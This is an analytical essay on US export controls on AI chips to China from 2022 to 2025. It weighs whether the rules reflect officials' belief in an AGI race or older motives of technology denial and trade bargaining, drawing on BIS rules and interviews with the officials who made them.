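# US AI chip export controls from 2022 to 2025 as evidence about AGI-race motives

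## Chip controls, AGI and the rival explanations

In October 2022 the United States stopped sales of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, tightened the ban in October 2023 and again in December 2024. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, BIS published a licensing system for AI chips that would have covered the whole world. Donald Trump's administration withdrew that system in May 2025. By the end of the year it had agreed to let Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sell China the H20 and the much more powerful H200, two chips the United States had blocked.

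Washington's motives for the controls are disputed. On one reading, officials believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive work, was only years away, and that whoever reached it first would keep a lasting lead. Other explanations do not require this belief. The motive matters because a government that thinks it is racing for AGI has reasons to cut corners on safety and to distrust any agreement to slow down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that such a race could end with a rival ahead, a war, or AI that nobody controls. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race.

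### What an AI chip does

An AI model such as a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer processes huge amounts of text or images and adjusts the weights little by little to improve the model's output. Running the finished model, called inference, uses the weights to produce an answer without changing them. Both training and inference consist of a few kinds of simple arithmetic, repeated many times in parallel. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens, are good at this kind of work. "Compute" means the computing power that training or inference uses.

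A training run needs far more compute than a single answer and can tie up tens of thousands of chips at once. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that most AI compute goes to inference, because popular models serve so many people. The paper cites Amazon's cloud business, which estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload. A country short of chips therefore struggles to train its own models and can run fewer copies of any good model it obtains, whether by theft or because the developer published the weights.

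A chip's usefulness depends on how many operations it can perform per second, how fast data reach it from memory, and how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. The best AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked memory in the same package as the processor. HBM often limits how fast these chips can run a model.

Governments can restrict chips in ways they cannot restrict ideas. Anyone who downloads a published paper or a set of weights can copy it almost for free, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption method. A chip is a physical object that customs officers can count, and nobody else can use it while one user occupies its full capacity. Very few companies can make a good one. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of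 the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90%. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) documents that Nvidia's chips keep improving rapidly. A buyer with no other supplier therefore falls further behind each year if the performance ceiling stays fixed.

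A limit on chip sales does not show where the chips end up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies an assumption behind the US rules, that somebody can check who uses a chip after the sale, notice when a middleman in a third country diverts it, and stop the restricted buyer from renting equivalent power from a cloud company or wiring together many weaker chips. The rules don't provide these abilities. Doing so takes inspectors and investigators, who cost money, so enforcement spending can be evidence about motive.

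### Licences, the Entity List and goods made abroad

Most American goods can be exported without a licence. BIS, which gets its authority chiefly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, keeps a list of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send them to certain destinations. How BIS treats licence applications matters as much as what is on the list. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each sale on its merits. Moving from the first policy to the second can turn a near-ban into steady trade without removing any chips from the list.

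BIS can also act against a particular customer through the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and other parties. To list a firm, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and the Treasury where appropriate, makes the decision, according to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The committee needs a majority vote to add a party to the list and a unanimous vote to remove one.

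Factories outside the United States make most of the world's advanced chips, and an ordinary export rule would not cover them. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a foreign factory relies on certain American software or chipmaking machines, BIS can require a licence for its products, even if they never enter the United States.

### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

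BIS used both tools against Huawei, a Chinese company and the world's largest maker of telecoms network equipment. In May 2019 it put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List with a presumption of denial. The official grounds, which did not include AI, came from a criminal indictment in which prosecutors accused Huawei of supplying goods, technology and banking services to Iran without a licence and of deceiving the officials who enforce sanctions on Iran.

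After the listing, Huawei's design arm, HiSilicon, could still design chips with American software and have them made in foreign factories that ran American machines. In May 2020, a year after the listing, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to such chips. In the Commerce Department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, complained of an "indigenization effort" that still depended on US technologies. But the May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy ready-made ones from other firms. In August 2020 BIS extended the control to chips designed by anyone. Ross said in a statement from the Commerce Department (2020) that Huawei sought advanced semiconductors "to fulfill the policy objectives of the Chinese Communist Party".

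*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) records that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refused a trade association's request to exempt even old technologies that had been on the market since 2011 or before, because it wanted to review every transaction. Its only concession was to review applications case by case for items that supported telecoms below the level of 5G, then the newest generation of mobile networks. The rest faced a presumption of denial. BIS was more lenient at home, where a temporary licence let existing networks keep running for well over a year because, according to one trade group, as many as a quarter of rural American carriers used Huawei equipment.

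BIS also did not block every way around its controls. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved research teams and design capabilities there. BIS did not put Honor on the list, according to Karen Sutter's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Meanwhile, American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. US policy in those years denied technology to selected firms but left much of the Chinese industry free to buy it.

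Trade bargaining was also part of the episode. A week after the 2019 listing, Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" but said in the same remarks that he "could imagine Huawei being possibly included in some form" in a trade deal with Beijing (The Japan Times, 2019). According to Fortune (2019), his administration consistently denied any link between its actions against Chinese telecoms companies and the trade talks, though Trump himself repeatedly linked them. He had already offered to intervene in the extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, if that would help him get a deal.

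By August 2020 the US government had moved to cut Huawei, a leading Chinese technology company, off from advanced chips. It had extended its law to foreign factories and closed two gaps in fifteen months, all without publicly citing AGI as a reason. Some officials may have held private views about AGI, but where the later rules on AI chips do no more than the Huawei measures did, they can be explained without it.

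### Three explanations

The closing-window view is that officials expected AGI, or AI of similar power, within years, and wanted a lead in compute during that period even if it required large sacrifices. This reasoning depends on believing that powerful AI is near, that compute largely decides who gets it, and that a lead at that moment lasts. Rendall and colleagues describe how a lead would last. AI systems that help with AI research could build better successors, which would do the research better still, and a small head start might grow until no one could catch up.

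Each of the three beliefs is disputed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though they note that forecasts have since moved much earlier and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. They also report objections that spies could make any advantage short-lived and that military countermeasures could blunt it. An official who rejected even one of the three beliefs would have much less reason to accept heavy losses for a head start. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the value of controls that only delay a rival depends entirely on what the temporary advantage delivers. A two-year delay could justify almost any sacrifice if AGI arrives during it, but would provide only an ordinary, passing edge if AGI arrives decades later.

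On the technology-denial view, officials wanted to keep a military rival behind in a key technology, whether or not AGI is near. This is the older idea. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the United States has long used export controls to keep advanced semiconductors from spreading. The case for restricting China in particular relies on what American officials call military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of putting commercial advances to military use. An official who thinks this way worries about weapons, codebreaking and surveillance, with no particular date in mind.

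On the trade-bargaining view, Washington set and lifted controls to win concessions, revenue or market share. After the H20 reversal of 2025, some former officials accused the administration of doing this. According to the Congressional Research Service, they complained that the US had previously made a practice of rejecting Beijing's attempts to negotiate on such terms. Trump's remarks about Huawei suggest that he himself had been less firm about this.

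Bans and sales don't by themselves show whether Washington believes in the AGI race, although much of the argument about the controls assumes they do because it considers only AGI and trade. Technology denial predicts most of the same bans. Some people who expect AGI soon also want to sell chips, because they think the way to win is to keep foreign developers dependent on American hardware and software (the American-stack argument). Other motives fit none of these views. In September 2022, weeks before the first ban, Rhodium Group's *Running Target* explained the coming controls without mentioning AGI. It cited a wish to preserve technological leadership, concern over military uses, and the approaching midterm elections, in which the White House did not want Republicans to outflank it on China.

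A single rule can also serve several purposes. In *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a 2024 analysis for the think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen counted three rationales behind the 2022 and 2023 rules: to cut off China's access to the future of AI, to stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and to limit the damage to American firms by letting them keep selling weaker chips. Rules with this mix of aims are consistent with any of the three rival explanations.

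### What each explanation predicts

Six tests can help distinguish the explanations: what a rule targets; how much the government tolerates in lost sales, retaliation and disputes with allies; how fast it closes known gaps; how readily it trades the control away; how much it spends on enforcement; and what officials themselves say. The table shows the behaviour one would expect if each explanation alone accounted for the controls.

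| Test | Closing-window view | Technology-denial view | Trade-bargaining view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Compute for training and running the best models, including rented compute | Chips, chipmaking tools and military-linked firms across many technologies | Whatever the other side most wants to buy |
| Price accepted | Very high, for a few years | Moderate, for as long as the rivalry lasts | Low; sales count as a gain |
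| Speed in closing gaps | Weeks or months | A year or so is tolerable | Follows the calendar of negotiations |
| Readiness to trade | Almost none | Some for older products, little for the best | High, at the right price |
| Enforcement spending | A large and early increase | Steady, in line with other controls | Small |
| Officials' own words | Short deadlines and a decisive lead | Weapons, surveillance, military modernisation | Deals, revenue, market share |

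Some of these tests are weaker than others. Officials can easily tailor their statements to the audience. A slow response to a loophole may result from a small staff and a long legal review. Congress sets the enforcement budget, so a small one may be poor evidence of what the White House wanted. The losses a government accepts for the controls and its willingness to trade them away deserve more weight, because both involve giving something up.

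They also share the difficulty that "the government" is many people. At least four departments sit on the Entity List committee, each with its own concerns, and the voting rule lets one department keep a firm listed after all the others have changed their minds. A control's persistence is therefore poor evidence that most officials still believe in it. In 2019 the president and his own administration gave incompatible accounts of the same policy within weeks. An adviser who expects AGI within the decade may propose a rule, a defence official who has never thought about AGI may support it, and a department that worries about exporters may get a clause removed. The useful question is which concern prevailed in a given decision and who had the power to make it prevail, and the answer can change from one decision to the next.

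An example with invented numbers shows how little evidence a single decision can provide. Suppose a ban on advanced chips in some year has an 80% chance of happening if the closing-window view is right, and a 70% chance if the technology-denial view is right. If the ban happens, the odds in favor of the closing-window view are multiplied by the ratio of those chances, 80 to 70, or about 1.14. Someone who began at even odds would move from 50% to 53% for the closing-window view. The ban fits that view very well but is almost no evidence for it, because it fits the technology-denial view nearly as well.

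Now suppose that the government sells the rival a powerful chip, and that this sale had a 10% chance of happening if the closing-window view is right and a 60% chance if the trade-bargaining view is right. The sale multiplies the odds in favor of the trade-bargaining view by six, so someone who began at even odds between the two now gives the closing-window view about a 14% chance. The size of the shift depends on the 10% estimate, and reasonable people will disagree about it. A reader who thinks that believers in AGI might well accept the American-stack argument could raise it to 30%, and then the same sale would only double the odds.

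## The October 2022 rule and the reasons given for it

The first ban on AI chips came in a letter on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia. The A100 was then Nvidia's leading AI chip, and the H100 was about to succeed it. Any computer containing either chip also needed a licence, according to a company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equalled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips. AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, made a similar announcement about its MI250 and MI250X.

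Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The regulations let BIS tell a single company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that its products will reach a military user. BIS rarely does so, according to *Trade Matters* (2022), a newsletter from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The government told Nvidia that the chips might be put to a "military end use" in China. The passages that Nvidia made public include no reason specific to AI.

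Nvidia warned that it could lose $400 million in sales that quarter, and its shares had their biggest intraday fall since March 2020, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The letter also put Nvidia's work on the H100 at risk because the company did some of it in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. But by 1 September the government had authorised Nvidia to send China the technology needed to develop the H100, and to export through its Hong Kong facility for another year. Nvidia did not mention any licence for Chinese customers.

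### A new standard for the American lead

On 16 September, three weeks after the letters, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning for such controls in a speech to a technology conference. He said the United States had until then used a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Each generation of chips has roughly one step smaller circuits than the last. He said this was no longer enough for "foundational" technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022)).

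The change matters more than the wording suggests. Under a sliding scale, the limit on what China may buy rises whenever American technology improves, so China keeps getting better technology. A government that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to raise the limit.

The speech contains little about AI. Sullivan expected three families of technology to matter most "over the coming decade": biotechnology, clean energy, and a group that included AI, microelectronics and quantum computing. As an example of what export controls could achieve, he said that Russia had resorted to putting dishwasher chips in its military equipment after that year's sanctions. He concluded that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent a sale. This reasoning is about denying technology to an adversary, although wanting the largest possible lead is also consistent with expecting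 AGI.

In a conversation published as Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council under Sullivan, said officials looked for targets that take years of accumulated engineering skill to copy, and he singled out chipmaking machines. He saw no point in restricting something that China could replicate overnight. He also saw no point in a control that merely handed an American firm's customers to a foreign competitor, so he called cooperation with other countries "really crucial". He spoke on 30 September, and BIS published the rule a week later without an agreement with other countries.

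### What the rule controlled

BIS released the rule on 7 October and brought it into force in stages over the next two weeks. It skipped the public comment period that another legal route would have required, citing an urgent need to counter China's actions, and invited comments afterwards.

The best-known part of the rule is its limit on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a processing score of at least 4,800. The score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent a number. Chips work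 faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication stops a manufacturer from appearing to double a chip's power by halving the precision. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits scores 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits.

The A100 only just exceeds the limit. NVIDIA rates it at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is

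312 × 16 = 4,992,

which is 4% over. Its NVLink connection to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly on the line. Nvidia also advertises a 16-bit speed of 624 trillion operations, which the A100 can reach if many of the numbers are zeros that it can skip, but BIS ignores this figure and counts only the ordinary one. The A100's predecessor, the V100, stayed legal whatever its score, because its link runs at 300 gigabytes per second, according to a presentation from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government computing centre. BIS had apparently taken the chip named in its August letter and drawn the line just beneath it.

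The condition on links relates to how companies train AI. They split a large model across many chips that must constantly exchange intermediate results, whereas a games console needs only one graphics chip. By restricting only chips that met both conditions, BIS left the console market unaffected. But designers could also avoid the rule by keeping a chip's full processing power and slowing its links, as Nvidia soon did.

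Applications to sell a chip over the limit faced a presumption of denial, though BIS expected about 1,600 a year. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule, which it had used against Huawei in 2020, to sales of these chips to any buyer in China.

A separate control covered supercomputers, because many weaker chips can be combined into a powerful machine. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that performs at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and the volume is a little under half that of an Olympic swimming pool. About 5,100 A100s running at their top 64-bit speed would reach 100 petaflops. A seller who knew that a chip was going into such a machine in China needed a licence even if the chip itself was under the limit. Simulations of physical events such as nuclear explosions generally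 need 64-bit numbers, while AI training can use 16 bits or fewer. The supercomputer control therefore best fits the aim of restricting weapons modelling, while the chip limit fits the aim of restricting AI.

BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Seven were national supercomputing centres, and others were AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

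The rest of the rule concerned China's ability to make its own chips. BIS added certain American chipmaking machines to its control list and required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew it was going to a factory in China that made advanced chips. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, gave the thresholds for advanced chips in her briefing on the rule: processors of 16 or 14 nanometres or below with newer, three-dimensional transistors; working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below; and flash storage (NAND) with 128 layers or more. The rule also covered parts that Chinese companies might use to build their own chipmaking machines. Factories in China owned by American or allied companies got case-by-case review, according to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022).

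Finally, BIS required American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States, to get a licence before helping a Chinese factory make chips beyond those limits, even if the goods involved had no American content. Sheehan (2022), who studies China's AI industry at the Carnegie Endowment, reported in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* that leading toolmakers had already stopped servicing equipment in Chinese factories, where many machines need maintenance every couple of days.

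### The official reasons

BIS gave its reasons at the start of the rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to make faster and more accurate military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS also wrote that China was using AI to track its citizens, and cited an American intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Because of military-civil fusion, an exporter often could not tell whether a Chinese customer was working for the armed forces, so BIS required a licence even when nobody could establish the final use.

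Kendler repeated most of this in her briefing on 13 October and added disinformation to the list of dangers. She presented the rule as an application of Sullivan's new policy on the size of the lead. She also quoted the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had set up. The Commission had said that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a human would give an advantage "in any field". When someone asked what parameters of AI the government had considered, she replied that the controls depended on the chips' technical features and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence".

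The quotation from the commission is the closest either text comes to AGI, but it isn't very close, because a machine can beat people at reading radar signals or planning supply routes without matching them at most cognitive work. Neither BIS nor Kendler mentioned AI that improves itself or a lead that nobody could later overcome. The only date BIS attached to AI was 2030, the year by which China had said it wanted to lead the world in the field.

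This omission is probably weaker evidence than it seems, because BIS had legal reasons to write about weapons. The Export Control Reform Act provides for controls on what Americans may do abroad in connection with nuclear devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence. To stop an American engineer from servicing a machine in Shanghai, BIS had to argue that the chips from that machine could contribute to one of these. The August letter similarly relied on a regulation about military users. An official privately worried about AGI would have had to sign much the same paragraphs. The official reasons show that the government considered military uses sufficient to justify the rule, but they can't rule out a further motive. Some of the people who wrote the rule have since spoken about their motives.

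### How analysts read the rule in October 2022

Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which CSIS published within days of the rule, was the most influential early reading. Allen described the new policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". He argued that the August letters made little sense by themselves. Nvidia held about 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, partly because so much software runs only on its products, and banning those sales alone would have given China's own chip designers the customers and revenue they lacked. The October rule cut off finished AI chips, the American software for designing them, the machines for manufacturing them and the components for building those machines. A Chinese company that tried to get round one of these restrictions would run into the next.

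He also thought the United States was now trying to push China below the level it had already reached, as well as stay ahead of it. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. The rule cut that production line off from American equipment, including older models.

Allen explains why Washington went so far mainly by pointing to China's military-civil fusion. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. The university obtained them anyway through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Allen reasoned that if China's government would not separate its armed forces from its companies, the only workable way to ban military use was to ban sales to everyone in China.

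Allen also took the rule as a sign that the administration believed the "hype" about AI's transformative potential and its importance for national security. He expected officials to hold the performance limit constant while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind every year. Of the interpretations from that month, his gives the closing-window view the most support. But he inferred it from the policy and did not report that anyone in government had told him so. "Transformative" is also a vaguer term than "AGI", and it implies no date.

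Sheehan focused more on what the government had put at risk. He argued that before October, American policymakers had faced a choice between damaging China's capabilities and keeping leverage over them. Chinese designers could have their chips made in Taiwan, so they did not need China's weaker factories. Those factories could buy foreign machines, so they did not need China's weaker toolmakers. The factories and toolmakers therefore lacked the demanding domestic customers from whom such firms learn. Cutting Chinese companies off from foreign partners would force them to work together, and they might eventually build an industry over which the United States had no leverage.

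The administration was betting that it could avoid this choice by also withholding components and expertise. Sheehan expected the controls to have a devastating effect over the first one to three years. He thought the effect would still be deep between four and ten years out, but that China would probably find other suppliers, partly because foreign companies would redesign their products to remove American parts. He recalled that after the US restricted satellite exports, the American share of the satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% a decade later. He considered the result beyond ten years deeply uncertain and did not rule out a strong, independent Chinese chip industry.

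### Target and price

The chip limit covered the hardware that companies use to train large AI models, which is what a government should target under the closing-window view. If compute decides who reaches AGI first, an official would want to keep A100s from Chinese laboratories and stop Chinese factories from making a substitute before the race was over. Technology denial leads to the same two measures. An official who regards AI as a military technology, and who has watched controls on military buyers fail since 2015, would also ban the best chips for all Chinese buyers and restrict chipmaking machines to protect the ban, even if he had no opinion about AGI.

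Some details of the rule fit denial slightly better. Flash storage with 128 layers does not limit AI training. It goes into ordinary consumer products, and Apple had been considering a Chinese supplier, YMTC, for the storage in some iPhones. Controlling YMTC's factories makes sense if the purpose was to hold back advanced chipmaking in general. The rule also restricted chips by destination, regardless of who owned the buyer. CSIS noted that a Chinese cloud company could still buy banned chips for a data centre in India. Anyone who believed that the next few years of compute would decide the AGI race should have been anxious to close that gap. However, the rule was a first attempt, and the gap may have been an oversight.

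The government also accepted the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in a single company's quarterly sales. It asked China for nothing in return and offered no terms for lifting the ban, so trade bargaining explains the rule poorly. But officials also tried to limit the cost. They spared games consoles, let foreign-owned factories apply for licences on easier terms, and gave companies that used China only for assembly or testing a temporary licence until April 2023. Kendler said that BIS had drawn the rule narrowly to have "the least possible impact on commercial activity". The cost was not high enough to point clearly to a belief in AGI.

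Acting before allies had agreed was a bigger risk than losing sales. BIS described the chip control as unilateral. Kendler said that the United States would propose the limits on machines to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, but only in 2023. The foreign direct product rule extended US controls to chips made abroad, but BIS did not apply it to chipmaking machines in the same way. Toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands could therefore take some of the business that American companies had just lost, and Chhabra had warned against this a week earlier. Sheehan doubted that the Japanese and Dutch governments would share Washington's view, since they had fewer technology giants, depended more on trade with China, and were not competing to be the dominant power.

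This haste might suggest that officials thought they had little time. So might Sheehan's forecast that the controls would hurt China most in the first few years and put American influence at risk later. That trade-off would appeal to a government that expected AGI within the decade, but should give pause to one that expected the rivalry to last fifty years. This is perhaps the best argument for the closing-window view from that autumn. But it works only if officials shared Sheehan's forecast, and Chhabra's remarks suggest they were more confident that the controls would last. He thought China could reproduce the machines only at tremendous cost and after a long time. Anyone who believed that would have expected the controls to work for years, and could have supported them whether they expected AGI in five years or fifty.

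## What the authors of the 2022 rule have said about AGI

Four people who helped make the October 2022 rule in Biden's White House have since discussed it in long interviews. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had the most authority. Tarun Chhabra ran technology policy under him. Ben Buchanan and Chris McGuire belonged to the small group of staff who pressed for the controls, and Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. They describe a bet on computing power, made before most people had heard of large language models. None of them says in these interviews that he expected AGI by a particular date while he was working on the rule.

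### The bet on scaling

The case for controlling compute relies on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and developers use the word "loss" for a measure of how wrong its predictions are. In 2020 Dario Amodei and other researchers, some of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, published evidence that loss falls in a regular way as developers spend more compute, provided that the model and its training data grow too. The relationship is a power law:

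loss = k × C^(−a),

where C is compute, and researchers estimate the constants k and a from experiments. Take a = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Each improvement of the same proportion costs ten times as much compute as the last.

An official who trusts this formula can expect AI to keep improving as long as companies keep buying more chips, even if nobody has a new idea. He can also expect a country with a tenth of the compute to have worse models, if its methods are no better. But he can't use the formula to predict what a model with a given loss will be able to do, or when it will match people at most cognitive work. The formula is also only an observed pattern, which might stop holding. Someone can therefore believe in scaling without believing that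 AGI is near.

Buchanan said in late 2025 that the scaling paper and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in May 2020, had convinced him and others who were about to join the administration. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that they arrived in 2021, when Covid and Afghanistan took up most of the White House's attention, and spent that year and the next getting the controls into place. He also said that in 2021 he believed, but could not prove, that AI would affect cyber operations and competition with China and would keep improving with more compute. He did not include AGI among these beliefs.

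McGuire worked in the White House science office and then on the National Security Council. On a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he said the administration had a "theory" that the scaling laws would hold. He said some colleagues were completely sure of it, while he thought it a strong possibility but "not at all a guarantee". According to McGuire, they all agreed that the controls would be worthwhile either way.

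He expected a model that could think as well as people, even if only at niche tasks, to be enormously valuable. The uses he had in mind included military logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and hacking. AGI would do all of these, but a collection of much narrower systems could too.

McGuire's account also weakens the argument that officials acted quickly in 2022 because they thought the benefits of the controls would soon fade. Sheehan had predicted that the controls would hurt China most in their first few years, but McGuire said officials had expected the harm to grow, because each generation of models would need more chips and staying even six months behind would become more expensive. He used this to explain why DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released an impressive model in early 2025, had not surprised him. He put the model's true cost at perhaps $500 million, which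 a state could still afford. He had an obvious reason to say this in 2026, when critics were citing DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed, but his reasoning does follow from the scaling laws.

The haste may also have had a cause outside AI. An unnamed official told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that China's military exercises in August 2022 had "clarified" the need to move fast. The official added that the controls were already well under way and were not a direct response to the exercises.

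### The reasons that were easier to explain

BIS justified the rule by pointing to nuclear weapons, military decision-making and surveillance. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies", and that everything the government had said about nuclear weapons and codebreaking was true.

Chhabra was more candid about how officials chose their arguments. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* (September 2025), he said that language models had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modelling was the easiest use of the chips for people to understand at the time. He said weapons designers do use such chips, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, suggested that such work might take 2% of the chips at most.

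Chhabra's account is the best evidence that the published reasons were incomplete. If it is right, nuclear modelling cannot by itself explain a ban that covered every Chinese buyer. But an official could have cared about language models in 2022 without thinking about AGI. Chhabra's example was a Chinese cloud company that already supplies computing and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies and would naturally add AI. That is a reason to deny China a technology, though a newer technology than the one BIS emphasised.

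In the same interview, Chhabra came close to stating the closing-window view in full. He said that Chinese developers had the engineers, electricity and money they needed and, "for this window", lacked only the hardware. He expected the window to last until China could make advanced chips in quantity, which he thought nobody could prevent. The window mattered because of what AI might do before it closed, and he said "we" still expected transformative capabilities within three years. He thought people should discount that forecast somewhat, but that even a 60% or 70% chance would have large consequences for strategy.

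By then Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, and he was giving the company's perspective. He explained the 2022 policy differently. He traced Sullivan's wish for the largest possible lead back to CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. CoCom's members had not tried to keep the Soviet Union only two generations behind. Chhabra said that this more generous standard became popular only after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great rival planning to fight it. He believed China was now making such plans, so he thought the standard had to be revisited. On this account, the 2022 policy revived a Cold War policy, and people could support it without any forecast about AI.

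### Sullivan's planning assumption

Sullivan's beliefs matter more than those of his staff because he could have stopped them. Buchanan said that Sullivan gave the group "a lot of rope" when few people in government cared about AI, and that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that a specialist could ignore.

In January 2025, with three days left in office, Sullivan called two journalists to warn that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America prevailed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He added that he was "not an AI doomer". Axios also reported that Biden's senior officials had been blunter in private than in public, and had said they calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first. The journalists gave this as the reason for the chip controls.

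The private remarks suggest that by the end of its term, the administration put competition with China above its other concerns about AI. They are harder to apply to 2022 because Axios did not name the officials or date the conversations. An official can also want to beat China at AI without believing that AGI will decide the contest.

Sullivan gave a fuller answer in August 2025 on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The host asked how "AGI-pilled" he was, meaning how convinced he was that AGI was near. Sullivan said that transformative AI within a couple of years was a "distinct possibility", that he had taken it very seriously in office, and that governments had to plan for it. He did not think it was inevitable by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed about it.

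He was more doubtful that the first country to reach AGI would stay ahead. That idea usually depends on AI that keeps improving itself, a notion he said he found hard to grasp. He thought it was too soon to tell whether either country could gain lasting dominance, and he expected both to coexist as major powers without either winning outright. Yet he accepted that AGI might be near, wanted the United States to develop powerful AI first, and thought that denying China the best chips would help.

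Sullivan said the controls were originally meant to deny a serious competitor technology it could use to gain a military advantage. Language models, he said, then "made us think differently" about which technologies to restrict. This suggests that the policy began as technology denial and that concern about advanced AI grew later. His account doesn't fully match Chhabra's memory that language models were already a big focus in 2022. Both men may be right, since the staff who designed the rule and the adviser who backed it could have had different reasons. Sullivan also recalled being impressed by AI demonstrations early in his time as national security adviser, so the importance of advanced AI was probably not a new idea to him when the rule came out.

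### Certainty, possibility and insurance

An official might support chip controls because he is sure that AGI is coming, because he thinks it might come and wants protection in case it does, or because he thinks the controls are worthwhile even if it never arrives. McGuire's claim that the policy would be worthwhile "no matter what" is an example of the third reason, and it makes support for the chip ban weak evidence of anyone's beliefs about AGI.

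To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chip ban does the United States 10 units of harm, and brings 20 units of benefit if AI remains an ordinary technology or 120 if very powerful AI arrives soon. The ban is worth having in either case, so both people who expect very powerful AI soon and people who doubt it would support it.

Now consider a harsher measure that costs a further 30 units and brings additional benefits of 10 in the ordinary case and 110 in the other. Its expected net gain is

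10 × (1 − p) + 110 × p − 30 = 100p − 20,

which is positive only if p is above 20%. A government's decision on the harsher measure therefore reveals more about its beliefs than its decision on the ban.

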